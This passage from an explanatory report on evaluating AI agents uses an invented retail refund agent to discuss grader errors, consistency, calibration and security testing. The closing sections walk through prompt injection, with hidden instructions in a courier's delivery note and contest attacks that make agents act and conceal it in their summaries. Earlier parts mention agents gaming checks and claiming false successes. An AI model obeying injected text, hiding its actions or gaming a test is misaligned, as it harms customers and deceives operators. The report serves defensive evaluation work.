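The two agree on 176 runs, or 88%, which sounds good. But a grader that passed every run would agree on 170, or 85%. A common correction is Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. With these totals, chance alone would produce 78.7% agreement, so

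κ = (0.88 − 0.787) / (1 − 0.787) ≈ 0.44.

The bottom-left figures matter more to the retailer. The model passed 18 of the 30 wrong runs, a false acceptance rate of 60%, though that rate is uncertain because there were only 30 wrong runs. It also passed 164 of the 170 correct runs, or 96.5%.

Known error rates make it possible to correct a pass rate. If q is the share of runs the model passes, t its pass rate on correct runs and f its pass rate on wrong ones, the true success rate is

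p = (q − f) / (t − f).

Here that gives (0.91 − 0.60) / (0.965 − 0.60), or 85%, which matches the human count. Because the denominator is small, every point of error in q becomes 2.7 points of error in p.

The formula also assumes that the grader's error rates stay the same when the agent changes. Suppose an update makes the agent's closing messages more confident, and false acceptances rise from 60% to 70% while true accuracy stays at 85%. The measured pass rate rises to 92.5%, which the old correction converts to 89%. The retailer would see a four-point improvement even though accuracy had not changed.

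Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, measured this problem on 20 pairs of coding-agent versions, using each project's own tests as the reference. Correcting the new version's score using error rates measured on the old version raised the average error in the comparison from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points. Graders also accepted failed work more often when it came from stronger agents. In customer service, one grader reversed a nine-point gap between two agents because it penalised a procedural habit that the reference score ignored. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) derives mathematical limits on such corrections and recommends human audits of a random sample. Li also recommends fresh labels on current outputs and testing both versions on the same tasks. The retailer should therefore repeat its 200-run exercise for each new version, at least on a smaller sample.

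### How often model graders err

Published agreement rates are often high. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a model grader agreed with the majority of three experts on 86% of runs (κ = 0.71). In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), agreement was 90.5% over 4,390 decisions on individual criteria. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) reports a κ of 0.84 to 0.92 for a grader that had a written list of subgoals, though the samples contained only a few dozen subgoals. *ClawTrack* (2026) reports 0.85, with the lowest agreement on whether the agent had properly verified its results.

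These averages give little information about the runs that worry a retailer most. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* covers 2,160 airline and shop conversations. Its model grader gave the same verdict twice in 98.2% of cases but agreed with the final-state score in only 56.2%. Human annotators confirmed 11 conversations in which the agent made a change the policy forbade, such as cancelling a booking it should have left alone. The grader passed 10 or 11 of them, depending on the set-up. A stronger model passed six. When given the policy document, it failed all 11 but also most of the correct conversations.

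A very simple program that compared only whether a change was due with whether one had happened also caught all 11. Eleven cases are few, and the program had the advantage of an answer key showing which tasks called for a change. The retailer has that information for its test cases but not for live requests. The program would also have missed the double refund and the $46 refund, because in both cases a payment was due and one was made.

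Advani tested how well five model graders, with five sets of instructions, could detect the false successes. Advani scored them by AUROC, the chance that a grader rates a random false success as more suspicious than a random real one. Guessing scores 0.5. No combination exceeded 0.65, and supplying the full task specification did not help. The graders treated confident wording as evidence of completion. A simpler classifier, which used only word frequencies, reached about 0.83 on unfamiliar tasks. If staff reviewed the 10% of runs it rated most suspicious, they would find 72% of the false successes, against 13% with the best model grader, though half of the flagged runs would be false alarms. The five graders were models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and current ones may do better. However, a retailer that can query its own ledger can check for a payment there and does not need to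 infer it from the agent's wording.

Sometimes a model grader notices a fault but the score does not reflect it. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied their company's ordering agent for a coffee brand in Singapore. The automated release check flagged none of 100 test conversations in which people confirmed 23 defects. In a set of 220 conversations, the model grader wrote 114 notes about faults in the cart or the confirmation step. Its form had headings only for intent, brand voice and personalisation, so it filed 113 of those notes under brand voice. None of the notes stopped a release, because the check responded only to crashes and a few fixed rules. A refund grader's form therefore needs a heading for each serious failure, such as payment without evidence, and a rule that any failure under that heading fails the run.

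### Separate scores for result, policy and tool use

An agent might pay the correct $38 without opening the photograph. The same shortcut would lead it to pay a customer whose kettle was intact, so the retailer should score this run as correct on result and wrong on policy.

Such runs are common in published tests. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* cites work by Rabinovich and colleagues on airline tasks, in which 8 to 17% of the calls that changed data broke the policy even though the final state was correct. Advani cites Cao and colleagues, who found procedural violations in 27 to 78% of successful τ-bench runs. They counted faults such as skipped checks and invented communications, and relied partly on model graders, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable.

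Tool use should have its own score because this helps engineers find the cause of a failure. Lassiter and Bent describe measures that score the choice of tool separately from the values the agent passes to it. In the $46 refund, the agent chose the right tool, order and card but the wrong amount. It would score 100% on tool choice, two out of three on values, and zero on fully correct calls. An engineer would then look at how the agent calculates refunds rather than how it chooses tools. A low tool score alone shouldn't fail a run, since an agent may reach the right result by a sensible route that the test's writer did not list.

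*MM-ToolSandBox*, whose tasks involve images, shows how separate scores can help identify why an agent fails. A run must pass on task completion, instruction following, tool use, side effects and accuracy of information. Claude 4.5 Opus failed 132 runs, and in 70 of them it completed the task but got information wrong, often because it misidentified an object in an image. A similar result for an agent that judges photographs of broken kettles would point to a problem with reading images, which extra instructions about the returns policy would not fix.

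### Weighting errors by their cost

Two agents can make the same number of mistakes and cost the retailer very different amounts. In this invented test of 1,000 requests, both agents are 95% accurate:

| Error | Cost of each | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes a simple case to staff | $5 | 40 | 5 |
| Refuses a valid refund | $25 | 8 | 15 |
| Pays a refund that is not due | $40 | 2 | 30 |
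| Total errors | | 50 | 50 |
| Total loss | | $480 | $1,600 |

If the test matches production, the difference at 10,000 requests a month is $11,200. An agent with 93% accuracy whose 70 errors were all needless handovers would cost $350, less than either.

The costs are estimates, so the retailer should check how much they would have to change to alter the ranking. With the other two costs fixed, Agent B would become cheaper only if a needless handover cost more than $37. A few minutes of staff time seems unlikely to cost that much, though it is more likely at night. Some errors, such as handing a customer's account to a thief at stage 4, have no sensible price. They need a separate limit, because a low average loss could otherwise hide them.

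### Accuracy by type of task

An overall accuracy figure can also hide a kind of work that the agent does badly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents finish research tasks without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimate was 46% in October 2026. For August to mid-October, the estimates by kind of work ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves models to users. A manager who relied on the 46% would supervise the agents too closely when they monitor training runs and too little when they write serving code.

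Changes in the mix of tasks also affect trends. The October figure was double March's 23%, but EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they assigned to agents. The increase may reflect better agents or users learning which tasks to give them.

At the refund desk, the breakdown might look like this (invented figures):

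| Type of request | Requests a month | Accuracy | Errors a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged goods | 7,000 | 98% | 140 |
| Wrong item sent | 2,000 | 96% | 80 |
| Parcel never arrived | 1,000 | 62% | 380 |
| All | 10,000 | 94% | 600 |

Requests about missing parcels make up a tenth of the total but produce nearly two-thirds of the errors. If staff handled those requests, the agent would be 97.6% accurate on the rest without any changes.

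### Passing the check without doing the work

A high score may also reflect a weak check. If 80% of the test requests deserve a refund, an agent that pays every claim in full, without reading the policy, gets 80% right. *StoreBench* (2026), a test in which agents run an online shop, measures such shortcuts with three scripted agents. One does nothing, one ships everything, and one uses every known trick to raise its score. *StoreBench* includes a task only if the script that uses tricks scores below every honest script. The script that ships everything earned a median of 65% of the best script's score but never reached the pass mark. The retailer could run a do-nothing agent and a script that pays every claim, which would take an afternoon to write, and report both scores beside the refund agent's. Agents sometimes find shortcuts deliberately, which is a matter for security testing.

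Even when an agent passes every test without cheating, its work may not be good enough for the people who have to use it. The best evidence comes from software, where code changes are often both tested automatically and reviewed by people. Four maintainers of the open-source projects scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 code changes by AI models from 2024 and 2025, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. They would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. That estimate is adjusted for the maintainers' strictness, as they accepted only 68% of a set of human changes that the projects had adopted. The agents had no chance to revise their work after feedback, as a human developer would, and newer models may do better.

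Reviewers may also apply a stricter standard when they know that AI wrote the code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) surveyed developers on how willing they were to accept, without further explanation, changes that had passed automated checks. For changes that reorganise code without altering what it does, 146 respondents rated AI-written work lower than human-written work, and 21 rated it higher. This may be prejudice, or it may come from experience with code that passed its tests and caused trouble later. Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI warns that tests taken from real projects can reject valid solutions because their writers had one particular change in mind.

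The retailer can measure acceptance directly. At stage 1, it can record how many drafts staff send unedited, how many they rewrite and why. Once the agent pays refunds itself, the retailer can count how many customers write again about the same order within two weeks. This count can reveal mistakes that the ledger check misses. For example, an agent may refund the correct $38 but tell the customer that the money will arrive today when the bank takes five days, so she writes again tomorrow.

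## Measuring stability: repeated runs, changed conditions and stated confidence

Suppose two refund agents each get 80% of test requests right. The steady agent succeeds on the same 80% every time. The variable agent has an 80% chance of success on every request, so it might refund a cracked kettle on Monday and refuse an identical claim on Tuesday. The retailer can find out which requests the steady agent gets wrong, perhaps those about missing parcels, and give them to staff. It can't do this with the variable agent, because any request might fail.

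Uneven decisions can also harm customers and expose the organisation to legal claims. Princeton's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a submission to a US standards agency, cites New York City's official chatbot, which gave ten journalists different wrong answers to the same question in 2024.

### Repeated runs of the same task

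The retailer has to run each request several times to tell the two agents apart. One measure is pass^k, the probability that all k runs of a task succeed. If the runs are independent and each succeeds with probability p, this is p^k. For the variable agent, pass^5 is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The steady agent has p = 1 on 80% of requests and p = 0 on the others, so its pass^5 is 80%.

Outcome consistency measures how far repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail. Rabanser and colleagues start from the variance of a pass-or-fail result, p(1 − p), which reaches its maximum of 0.25 when success is a coin toss. They divide the variance by that maximum and subtract the result from 1:

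1 − p(1 − p)/0.25 = 1 − 4p + 4p² = (2p − 1)²

They then average over all tasks. The steady agent scores 1, because p = 1 and p = 0 both give 1, while the variable agent scores 0.6² = 0.36. Two runs of the same task disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), so outcome consistency equals 1 minus twice the chance of disagreement.

| | Steady agent | Variable agent |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
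| All five runs succeed (pass^5) | 80% | 33% |
| At least one of five succeeds (pass@5) | 80% | 99.97% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.36 |
| Chance that two runs disagree | 0% | 32% |

Testers don't know p, so they put the observed success rate p̂ into the formula, which makes agents look steadier than they are. With five runs, chance scatters p̂ around p with a variance of p(1 − p)/5. The formula squares 2p̂, so the scatter adds four times that variance to the average score:

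E[(2p̂ − 1)²] = (2p − 1)² + 4p(1 − p)/5

The variable agent would score 0.49 on average instead of 0.36, and even a coin toss would score 0.20. To remove the excess with five runs, a tester can subtract the score from 1, multiply the result by 5/4, and subtract that from 1. With K runs, the multiplier is K/(K − 1). For the variable agent, 1 − 1.25 × 0.512 gives 0.36. The correction works for averages over many tasks, but on a single task it can produce a negative number.

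The Princeton team says on its public dashboard, the *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, that it deliberately uses the uncorrected formula because it aims to describe the runs that took place. The retailer needs the correction because it wants to know how its agent will treat the next customer. Older figures also need care, because the team's first formula gave a score of 0 to every task whose runs were not unanimous. The range of 30% to 75% that Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan reported for outcome consistency in *New Paper* comes from that version.

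Estimates of pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k runs, can also mislead. *AgentWorld* (2026) gives the usual formula, which divides the number of ways to pick k runs from the c successes by the number of ways to pick k from all n runs. With eight successes in ten runs and k = 8, this gives 1/45, or 2.2%. *AgentWorld* interprets this as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience, but an agent with a true success rate of 80% would succeed eight times in a row 17% of the time. The formula is right on average, but for one task with ten runs and k = 8, it can only give 0, 2.2%, 20% or 100%. Testers should therefore keep k well below n and average over the whole test set.

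The success counts are also useful without being combined into a score. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) sorts tasks into those an agent always solves, sometimes solves and never solves. At the refund desk, requests that never succeed could be removed from the agent's domain. The trajectories of those that sometimes succeed are worth reading, since an ambiguous line in the returns policy may be causing the inconsistency. To compare two versions of an agent, the paper uses the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares the number of successes task by task. It can detect a general shift from one success in three to two in three, even if no task succeeds every time.

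### Why identical runs differ

A language model usually picks each next piece of text partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero the model always takes the most likely option, but its runs can still differ. *WatchPoint* (2026), a test of agents that build websites, ran one model twice at temperature zero, and 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) passed in one run and failed in the other. By the relation above, that is an outcome consistency of 0.77. With another model, the pass rate on one project fell from 60% to 25% between two runs with nothing changed. A developer who had edited the agent's instructions between those runs would probably have blamed the edit.

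Rabanser and colleagues attribute such differences partly to rounding, which depends on the order in which the hardware does its arithmetic, and to how many other requests the server is handling. A retailer that rents a model from a provider can't control either.

Inconsistent results sometimes come from the serving software. In *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026), agents extracted facts from technical datasheets. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.1 passed all 25 items in every repeat, but a Qwen model got the same verdict each time on only 13. The cause was a known conflict between Qwen's reasoning mode and the software that ran it. With reasoning switched off, the model passed 25, 24 and 24 items in three repeats. A poor consistency score is a reason to examine the whole deployment before replacing the model.

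### Differences in path and cost

Rabanser and colleagues compare the paths that runs take in two ways. They compare how often each type of action occurs in each run. They also compare the order of actions by counting the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other, then dividing by the length of the longer one.

Suppose the agent normally searches the orders, reads the policy, opens the photograph, pays and writes to the customer. If it reads the policy before it searches the orders, the mix of steps is unchanged and scores 1, but the order scores 0.6 because turning one sequence into the other takes two edits out of five steps. If it instead skips the photograph, it scores about 0.89 on the mix and 0.8 on the order. The harmless swap therefore lowers the order score more than the missing evidence does. Path scores help whoever audits the logs, but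 the retailer still needs a separate check that every required step took place.

Resource consistency describes how much the cost, time or number of tool calls varies between runs of the same task. The formula is e^(−v), where v is the standard deviation divided by the mean, averaged over the resources. If five runs of the kettle case cost 2, 2, 2, 2 and 12 cents, the mean and the standard deviation are both 4 cents, so v is 1 and the score is 0.37. Rabanser and colleagues count only successful runs because a run that gives up early uses few resources without completing the task.

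### Changed conditions

Robustness is the share of its performance that an agent keeps when conditions change. Rabanser and colleagues divide accuracy under the changed conditions by accuracy under normal ones and cap the result at 1. They calculate this score separately for tool faults, changed data formats and reworded requests. If the refund agent is 94% accurate normally, 92% with tool faults and 85% with reworded requests (invented figures), it scores 0.98 for faults and 0.90 for rewording.

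Testers need to report the ratio with the baseline, since an agent that gets 20% right with or without faults scores a perfect 1. The baseline should come from several runs, because a tester may otherwise mistake ordinary variation between runs for sensitivity to the change.

A reworded message has to keep every fact that bears on the decision. "Kettle came broken, refund pls" is a fair version of the customer's complaint, but "my kettle broke" is not, because it could mean the damage happened after delivery. Before the test, someone should compare each rewording with the original, which takes seconds per message.

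### Stated confidence

An agent that could recognise when it is likely to fail would be easier to trust, because it could pass those cases to a person. Testers can ask the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 and compare the ratings with the results. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) defines the target as the probability that the whole run will succeed, given everything that has happened so far. It rejects predicting only whether the current step is correct, because long tasks can have several acceptable next steps.

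Rabanser and colleagues use three measures, each with a maximum of 1:

- Calibration groups runs by stated confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and success rate in each group, and subtracts the weighted average gap from 1.
- Discrimination is the AUROC of the stated confidence: the chance that a random successful run has a higher figure than a random failed one (0.5 for guessing).
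- The Brier score is 1 minus the average squared difference between the confidence and the result, which counts as 1 for success and 0 for failure. It reflects both calibration and discrimination.

Three hypothetical agents are each right in 70 of 100 runs. The calculation groups their stated confidence into ranges ten points wide and counts a tie as half a correct ranking.

| Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | Calibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
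|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| 95% | 30% | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 99% | 97% | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.72 |

The agent that always states 70% is perfectly calibrated, but its stated confidence doesn't help the retailer choose which requests to pass to staff. The agent that states 99% or 97% is badly overconfident, yet sending every request below 98% to a person would catch all 30 errors. Discrimination therefore matters more than calibration for handovers, provided that the retailer sets the threshold from test results rather than taking the stated confidence at face value.

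### When the agent should hand over

The costs from the accuracy test give a first threshold. If a needless handover costs $5 and a refund that is not due costs $40, the agent should hand over whenever (1 − c) × 40 exceeds 5, where c is its real chance of being right. That happens below 87.5%. (The sum treats every error as a wrong payment.)

This rule fails when an agent is overconfident. In the question-answering tests of *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol gave almost all its answers a confidence of 90 to 100. Its stated confidence averaged about 98%, but it was right about 82% of the time. If the refund agent were equally overconfident, the expected loss on each payment would appear to be $0.80 but would really be $7.20, which is more than a handover would cost. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated in the plain version of the test and mildly overconfident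 when the evidence was buried among other material.

To correct this, the retailer can recalibrate the agent's stated confidence by replacing it with the actual success rate of test runs in the same confidence range, such as 95 to 100. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) likewise advises treating agents' confidence as useful for ranking cases, but not as a probability until it has been adjusted. Recalibration cannot fix poor discrimination, though. If right and wrong runs get the same stated confidence, any threshold sends either both or neither to staff.

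The timing of the confidence question also matters. Rabanser and colleagues ask it after the task is finished, by which time a refund would already have been paid. Earlier estimates tend to be worse. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models read the description of a command-line task and estimated their chance of success before acting. Every model was overconfident, by 13 to 41 percentage points, and the smallest models were among the worst. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), average confidence was 77% halfway through long tasks and still 65% at the end, although only 31% of runs succeeded. The retailer should therefore ask just before the payment call, after the agent has seen the evidence, and calibrate the agent's confidence using answers collected at that same point.

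Even a well-placed question may not get an agent to hand over a task. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tested whether agents in multi-stage data analysis could correctly choose whether to proceed, divert or stop. On tasks that required diverting, 11 of 13 agents never got every decision right in all three attempts, and the best agent did so on 11% of them. Such agents fail consistently, so repeating the run doesn't help. This is another reason to build handover triggers, such as a missing photograph, into the harness.

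Differences between runs can be used to trigger staff review. The harness could have the agent decide each case twice, with payment disabled, and send the case to staff if the decisions differ. If the only options are to pay or refuse, the variable agent gets both decisions right in 64% of cases, gives different decisions in 32% and gets both wrong in 4%. Staff would receive about a third of the requests, and 94% of the remaining decisions would be correct. The steady agent would always give the same decision twice, so this method would catch none of its errors.

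### The Princeton experiment

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University have made the most complete measurement of these properties so far, and their study supplied most of the formulas above. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two sets of tasks. The first was GAIA, which has 165 questions that require web browsing, files and several steps of reasoning. The second was the 26 τ-bench airline tasks without known faults.

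Each agent attempted every task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. GPT-4o wrote five paraphrases of each request with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. In separate tests, the team injected faults at a rate of 20% and changed the formats. The team chose its metrics before the experiments, so the results could not influence the choice.

Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but the combined reliability score rose only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA. This score is the unweighted average of consistency, robustness and the Brier score. Hsu and colleagues would keep such metrics separate and set minimum results before the runs, and the details below support that approach.

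The table compares three of the models on the airline tasks. Its figures come from the dashboard's pages *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

| | Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
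| Mix of actions | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Order of actions | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Resource consistency | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Robustness to faults | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Robustness to changed formats | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Robustness to paraphrases | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Calibration | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Discrimination | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Brier score | 0.38 | 0.70 | 0.84 |

**Consistency.** Accuracy rose from 20.5% for Claude 3 Haiku to 79.5% for GPT-5.5, while outcome consistency rose by only 0.07. The two accuracies are equally far from 50%, so the consistency formula favours neither model. After correction for the five runs, GPT-5.5 scores 0.79, which means two of its runs disagree on about one task in nine. Each of the three models fails mostly on the same tasks from run to run. If GPT-5.2 had a 60.3% chance of success on every task, it would score about 0.23 with five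 runs, instead of its actual 0.80.

Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they know more ways to approach a task. Smaller models probably also score well partly because they fail the same tasks every time. In the GAIA results on Princeton's *Benchmark* page, the least accurate model answers 12.9% of questions correctly and the most accurate answers 79.2%, yet both score 0.84 for outcome consistency. Reports of consistency should therefore include pass^k, because a task that an agent always fails raises its consistency score but not its pass^k.

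Across the 15 models, the mix of actions was more stable than the order. Costs varied most on GAIA, where Gemini and many Claude models took far more actions on the harder questions. Results for one kind of work are a poor guide to results for another. GPT-5.5's overall consistency was 0.84 on the airline tasks and 0.61 on GAIA, according to Princeton's *Agent* page for the model.

**Robustness.** The models differed more in their robustness to paraphrased requests than to technical faults. On GAIA, robustness to paraphrases ranged from 0.66 to 1.00, while 14 of the 15 models scored at least 0.95 for robustness to faults. On the airline tasks, most of the leading models handled paraphrases well, perhaps because a misread request can lead to only a few possible tool calls.

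Two details of the method weaken this comparison. In the published code, a faulty call gets up to three automatic retries, which succeed with probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%. An agent would therefore encounter a lasting fault in only about 2% of its calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), a mild test that most agents should pass. The paraphrases also did not always preserve the task. One original question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, but a paraphrase names both France and Paris, which leaves only the population to find. The only filter the paper describes cleaned up formatting and dropped very short paraphrases.

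The calibration of stated confidence improved clearly in recent models, and Claude models did best. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models got worse. A model's stated confidence can thus match its overall success rate without showing which tasks it will fail. Even the τ-bench evidence is mixed. According to the paper's appendix, most models' confidence there was no better than chance at picking out correct runs, with modest exceptions for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7, but GPT-5.5's discrimination score of 0.72 is well above chance.

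The study has limits, most of them acknowledged in the paper. Its two sets of tasks are a narrow sample of agents' work, with only 26 airline tasks, and each set ran in a single harness. Running agents at temperature zero may make them look steadier than they would be at the setting that gives the best accuracy. Princeton also had to block three ways agents could reach GAIA's answers, including copies of the test on the web, before it published the final figures. The results do not cover models released after May 2026, which are much more capable.

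### Newer models

On some work, newer models get nearly the same result each time they repeat a task. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), GPT-6 Astra attempted 50 tasks on a desktop computer five times each. In one set-up, it solved 40 tasks every time, five only some of the time and five never. Its accuracy was 86.8%, its pass^5 was 80% and its outcome consistency was 0.92 after correction. In the other set-up, taking the best of five attempts instead of one raised the success rate only from 87.2% to 88.0%.

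The same model is much less consistent on harder tasks. *Unsatz* (2026) had agents attempt scientific-discovery problems three times each. GPT-6 Astra had the same outcome every time on 12 of 20 problems, and Claude Fable 5.1 on 13. Both models solved roughly half of the problems, and outcomes vary most when the chance of success is near one half. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), coding agents' pass^3 scores were typically between a third and a half of their pass@3 scores.

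*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a test of engineering tasks in unfamiliar code, shows how an average can hide this variation. Claude Fable 5.1 had the most stable overall score of any model tested, moving by only about 0.4 points between runs, because rises on some tasks cancelled falls on others. But its results on individual tasks varied the most, with a typical spread of 16.9 points. A retailer that reruns its whole test set and gets 94% again has learned very little about whether the same customers would get the same decisions.

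### Does enough capability make stability redundant?

A perfectly accurate agent is also perfectly consistent, so one could object that good enough models need no separate stability test. Rabanser and colleagues reply that this holds only at perfect accuracy and that current agents are far from it. The mathematics supports the objection more than their reply suggests, because the minimum possible consistency rises with accuracy once accuracy exceeds 50%. For an agent with average accuracy a, outcome consistency is at least (2a − 1)², which is 0.36 at 80% accuracy, 0.81 at 95% and 0.96 at 99%.

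The pattern of an agent's errors still matters when its accuracy is high. At 99% accuracy, the refund agent would make 100 errors in 10,000 requests. If the errors all fell on one kind of request, staff could handle those requests instead. Otherwise, the retailer would have to accept the errors or check every request. Rabanser and colleagues estimated that high-stakes unattended work needs 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before the pattern stops mattering. They doubted that agents were on course to reach this, though they wrote before GPT-6 Astra existed.

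That standard seems too strict for small refunds. A hundred scattered $40 errors a month cost $4,000, which may be less than the staff time needed to prevent them. The standard is more convincing for stage 4, where one error could give a stranger control of a customer's account. A high accuracy score also doesn't measure robustness. An agent could get 99% of neatly typed requests right and far fewer of those typed in a hurry on a phone.

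### When varied paths are desirable

Variation between runs is useful for some work. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of a brainstorming tool, which would be of little use if it always produced the same ideas. In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), agents tried to improve machine-learning methods for scientific problems. Gains from ordinary engineering recurred in every run, while gains that depended on a new insight varied more. The researchers care most about the best run, because one good idea is enough.

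Coding can benefit in the same way if there is a reliable way to check solutions. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Claude Opus 5.5 earned full marks at least once in five runs on 47 tasks, and GPT-6 Astra did so on 36. But GPT-6 Astra earned full marks in all five runs on 15 tasks, compared with 9 for Claude Opus 5.5. Claude Opus 5.5 is therefore the better choice for someone who can generate five solutions and test them, and GPT-6 Astra is better for someone who will use the first solution.

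A refund desk usually has to act on the agent's first decision, because it can't issue several refunds and keep the best one. At stage 1, however, the agent could write several drafts for an employee to choose from, and variation would do no harm. From stage 3 on, the retailer should require the agent to reach the same decision and amount whenever the facts are the same, and to open the photograph before making any payment. The agent can still vary the wording of its replies and look up the order before or after the policy.

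## Testing security behaviour

An agent that handles ordinary requests accurately and consistently may still fail when somebody tries to misuse it. Security tests therefore have to establish whether the agent resists hostile input, whether it keeps to its permissions and rules when nobody is attacking it, and whether the controls around it stop a prohibited action that it attempts. The controls can work in a run where the agent fails. Suppose a courier's delivery note contains hidden instructions, and the refund agent obeys them by requesting a payment to a stranger's card. If the payment credential works only for the original card, no money moves. A tester who looked only at the ledger would count the run as safe, even though the agent obeyed the hidden instructions.

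### A threat list for the refund agent

The delivery note is an example of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads to make it act against its user or operator. This can work because the model receives the retailer's instructions, the customer's message and the courier's note as text, and nothing in the text reliably shows which of them has authority. An injection is direct when the attacker writes to the agent, and indirect when the attacker plants text in something the agent reads while serving somebody else.

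Before testing, the retailer should list who could cause harm and how. This list is invented:

| Who causes the harm | What they control | What goes wrong | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dishonest customer | Message and photograph | The agent pays a refund that is not due | The agent's judgement; the $50 cap and daily ceiling |
| An outsider, such as a courier | A field in the order record | The agent pays a stranger or reveals a customer's address | A credential that pays only the original card; messages that go only to the customer concerned |
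| A thief posing as a customer (stage 4) | Message and some stolen personal details | The agent changes the email address, and the thief takes over the account | An identity check before any change |
| A vandal | Many messages, or one record that many cases share | The agent stops paying valid refunds | Limits on messages per account; handover to staff |
| Nobody | Nothing | The agent pays the wrong amount, or does more than the customer asked | Caps, required steps, a log |

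Dishonest customers deserve the most test cases. If one asks for a $45 refund to the original card on his own order, the request is within every limit the retailer has set, so no gate will stop it. The retailer also can't filter instructions out of customers' messages, because an honest refund request is an instruction too.

### Usefulness under attack

AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024, pairs ordinary tasks with goals that an attacker might have, such as a transfer from the user's bank account. Testers still use its three measures:

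- Utility without attack is the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completes when nobody interferes.
- Utility under attack is the share of attacked cases in which the agent completes the user's task and does nothing the attacker wanted.
- Attack success rate is the share of attacked cases in which the agent does what the attacker wanted.

The retailer needs all three, as two invented agents show:

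| | Agent that carries on | Agent that stops |
|---|---|---|
| Utility without attack | 94% | 94% |
| Utility under attack | 90% | 40% |
| Attack success rate | 2% | 0% |
| Neither | 8% | 60% |

The agent that stops has the lower attack success rate, but a vandal who can write in delivery notes could make it halt most refunds. If every "neither" case goes to staff at $5 and every successful attack costs $40, 100 attacked cases cost $120 with the first agent and $300 with the second. At stage 4, where a customer may lose her account in a successful attack, the second agent could easily be preferable.

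The definition of a successful attack also affects the measured success rate. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes a contest on AgentDojo tasks in which people's attacks counted only if the agent completed both the user's task and the attacker's. The automated attacks in the same study only had to achieve the attacker's goal. A tester should record which rule applies, because the stricter one gives a lower rate for the same agent.

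### Results from competitions and system cards

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a public contest that the security company Gray Swan ran with AI developers and government institutes. In the contest, 464 people made 271,588 attempts to attack 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Each attacker controlled part of one item that the agent would read, such as an email or a web page. To succeed, the attack had to cause a specified harmful action and, in nearly all scenarios, leave no sign of it in the agent's reply. In one scenario, the attack had to make an assistant mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

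Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Agents that call tools in settings such as shops and finance were the most vulnerable, at 4.8%, compared with 3.1% for agents that operate a computer screen and 2.5% for coding agents. General capability was only weakly related to resistance, so a retailer can't assume that the most accurate model is also the hardest to attack.

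These rates understate how often the agents took the harmful action. Gemini 2.5 Pro took it in about 16% of attempts, and roughly half of those attempts also met the conditions on the reply. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 took it in 1% to 3%. Concealment matters when a person reads the agent's summary and might notice something odd. But once the agent has paid a refund, the money is gone, so the retailer should count every such payment, whatever the reply contains.

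Attackers succeeded at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios against Claude Opus 4.5, and in all 37 against Gemini 2.5 Pro. A model can therefore have an attack success rate of 0.5% per attempt and still be vulnerable in about a third of the scenarios tested.

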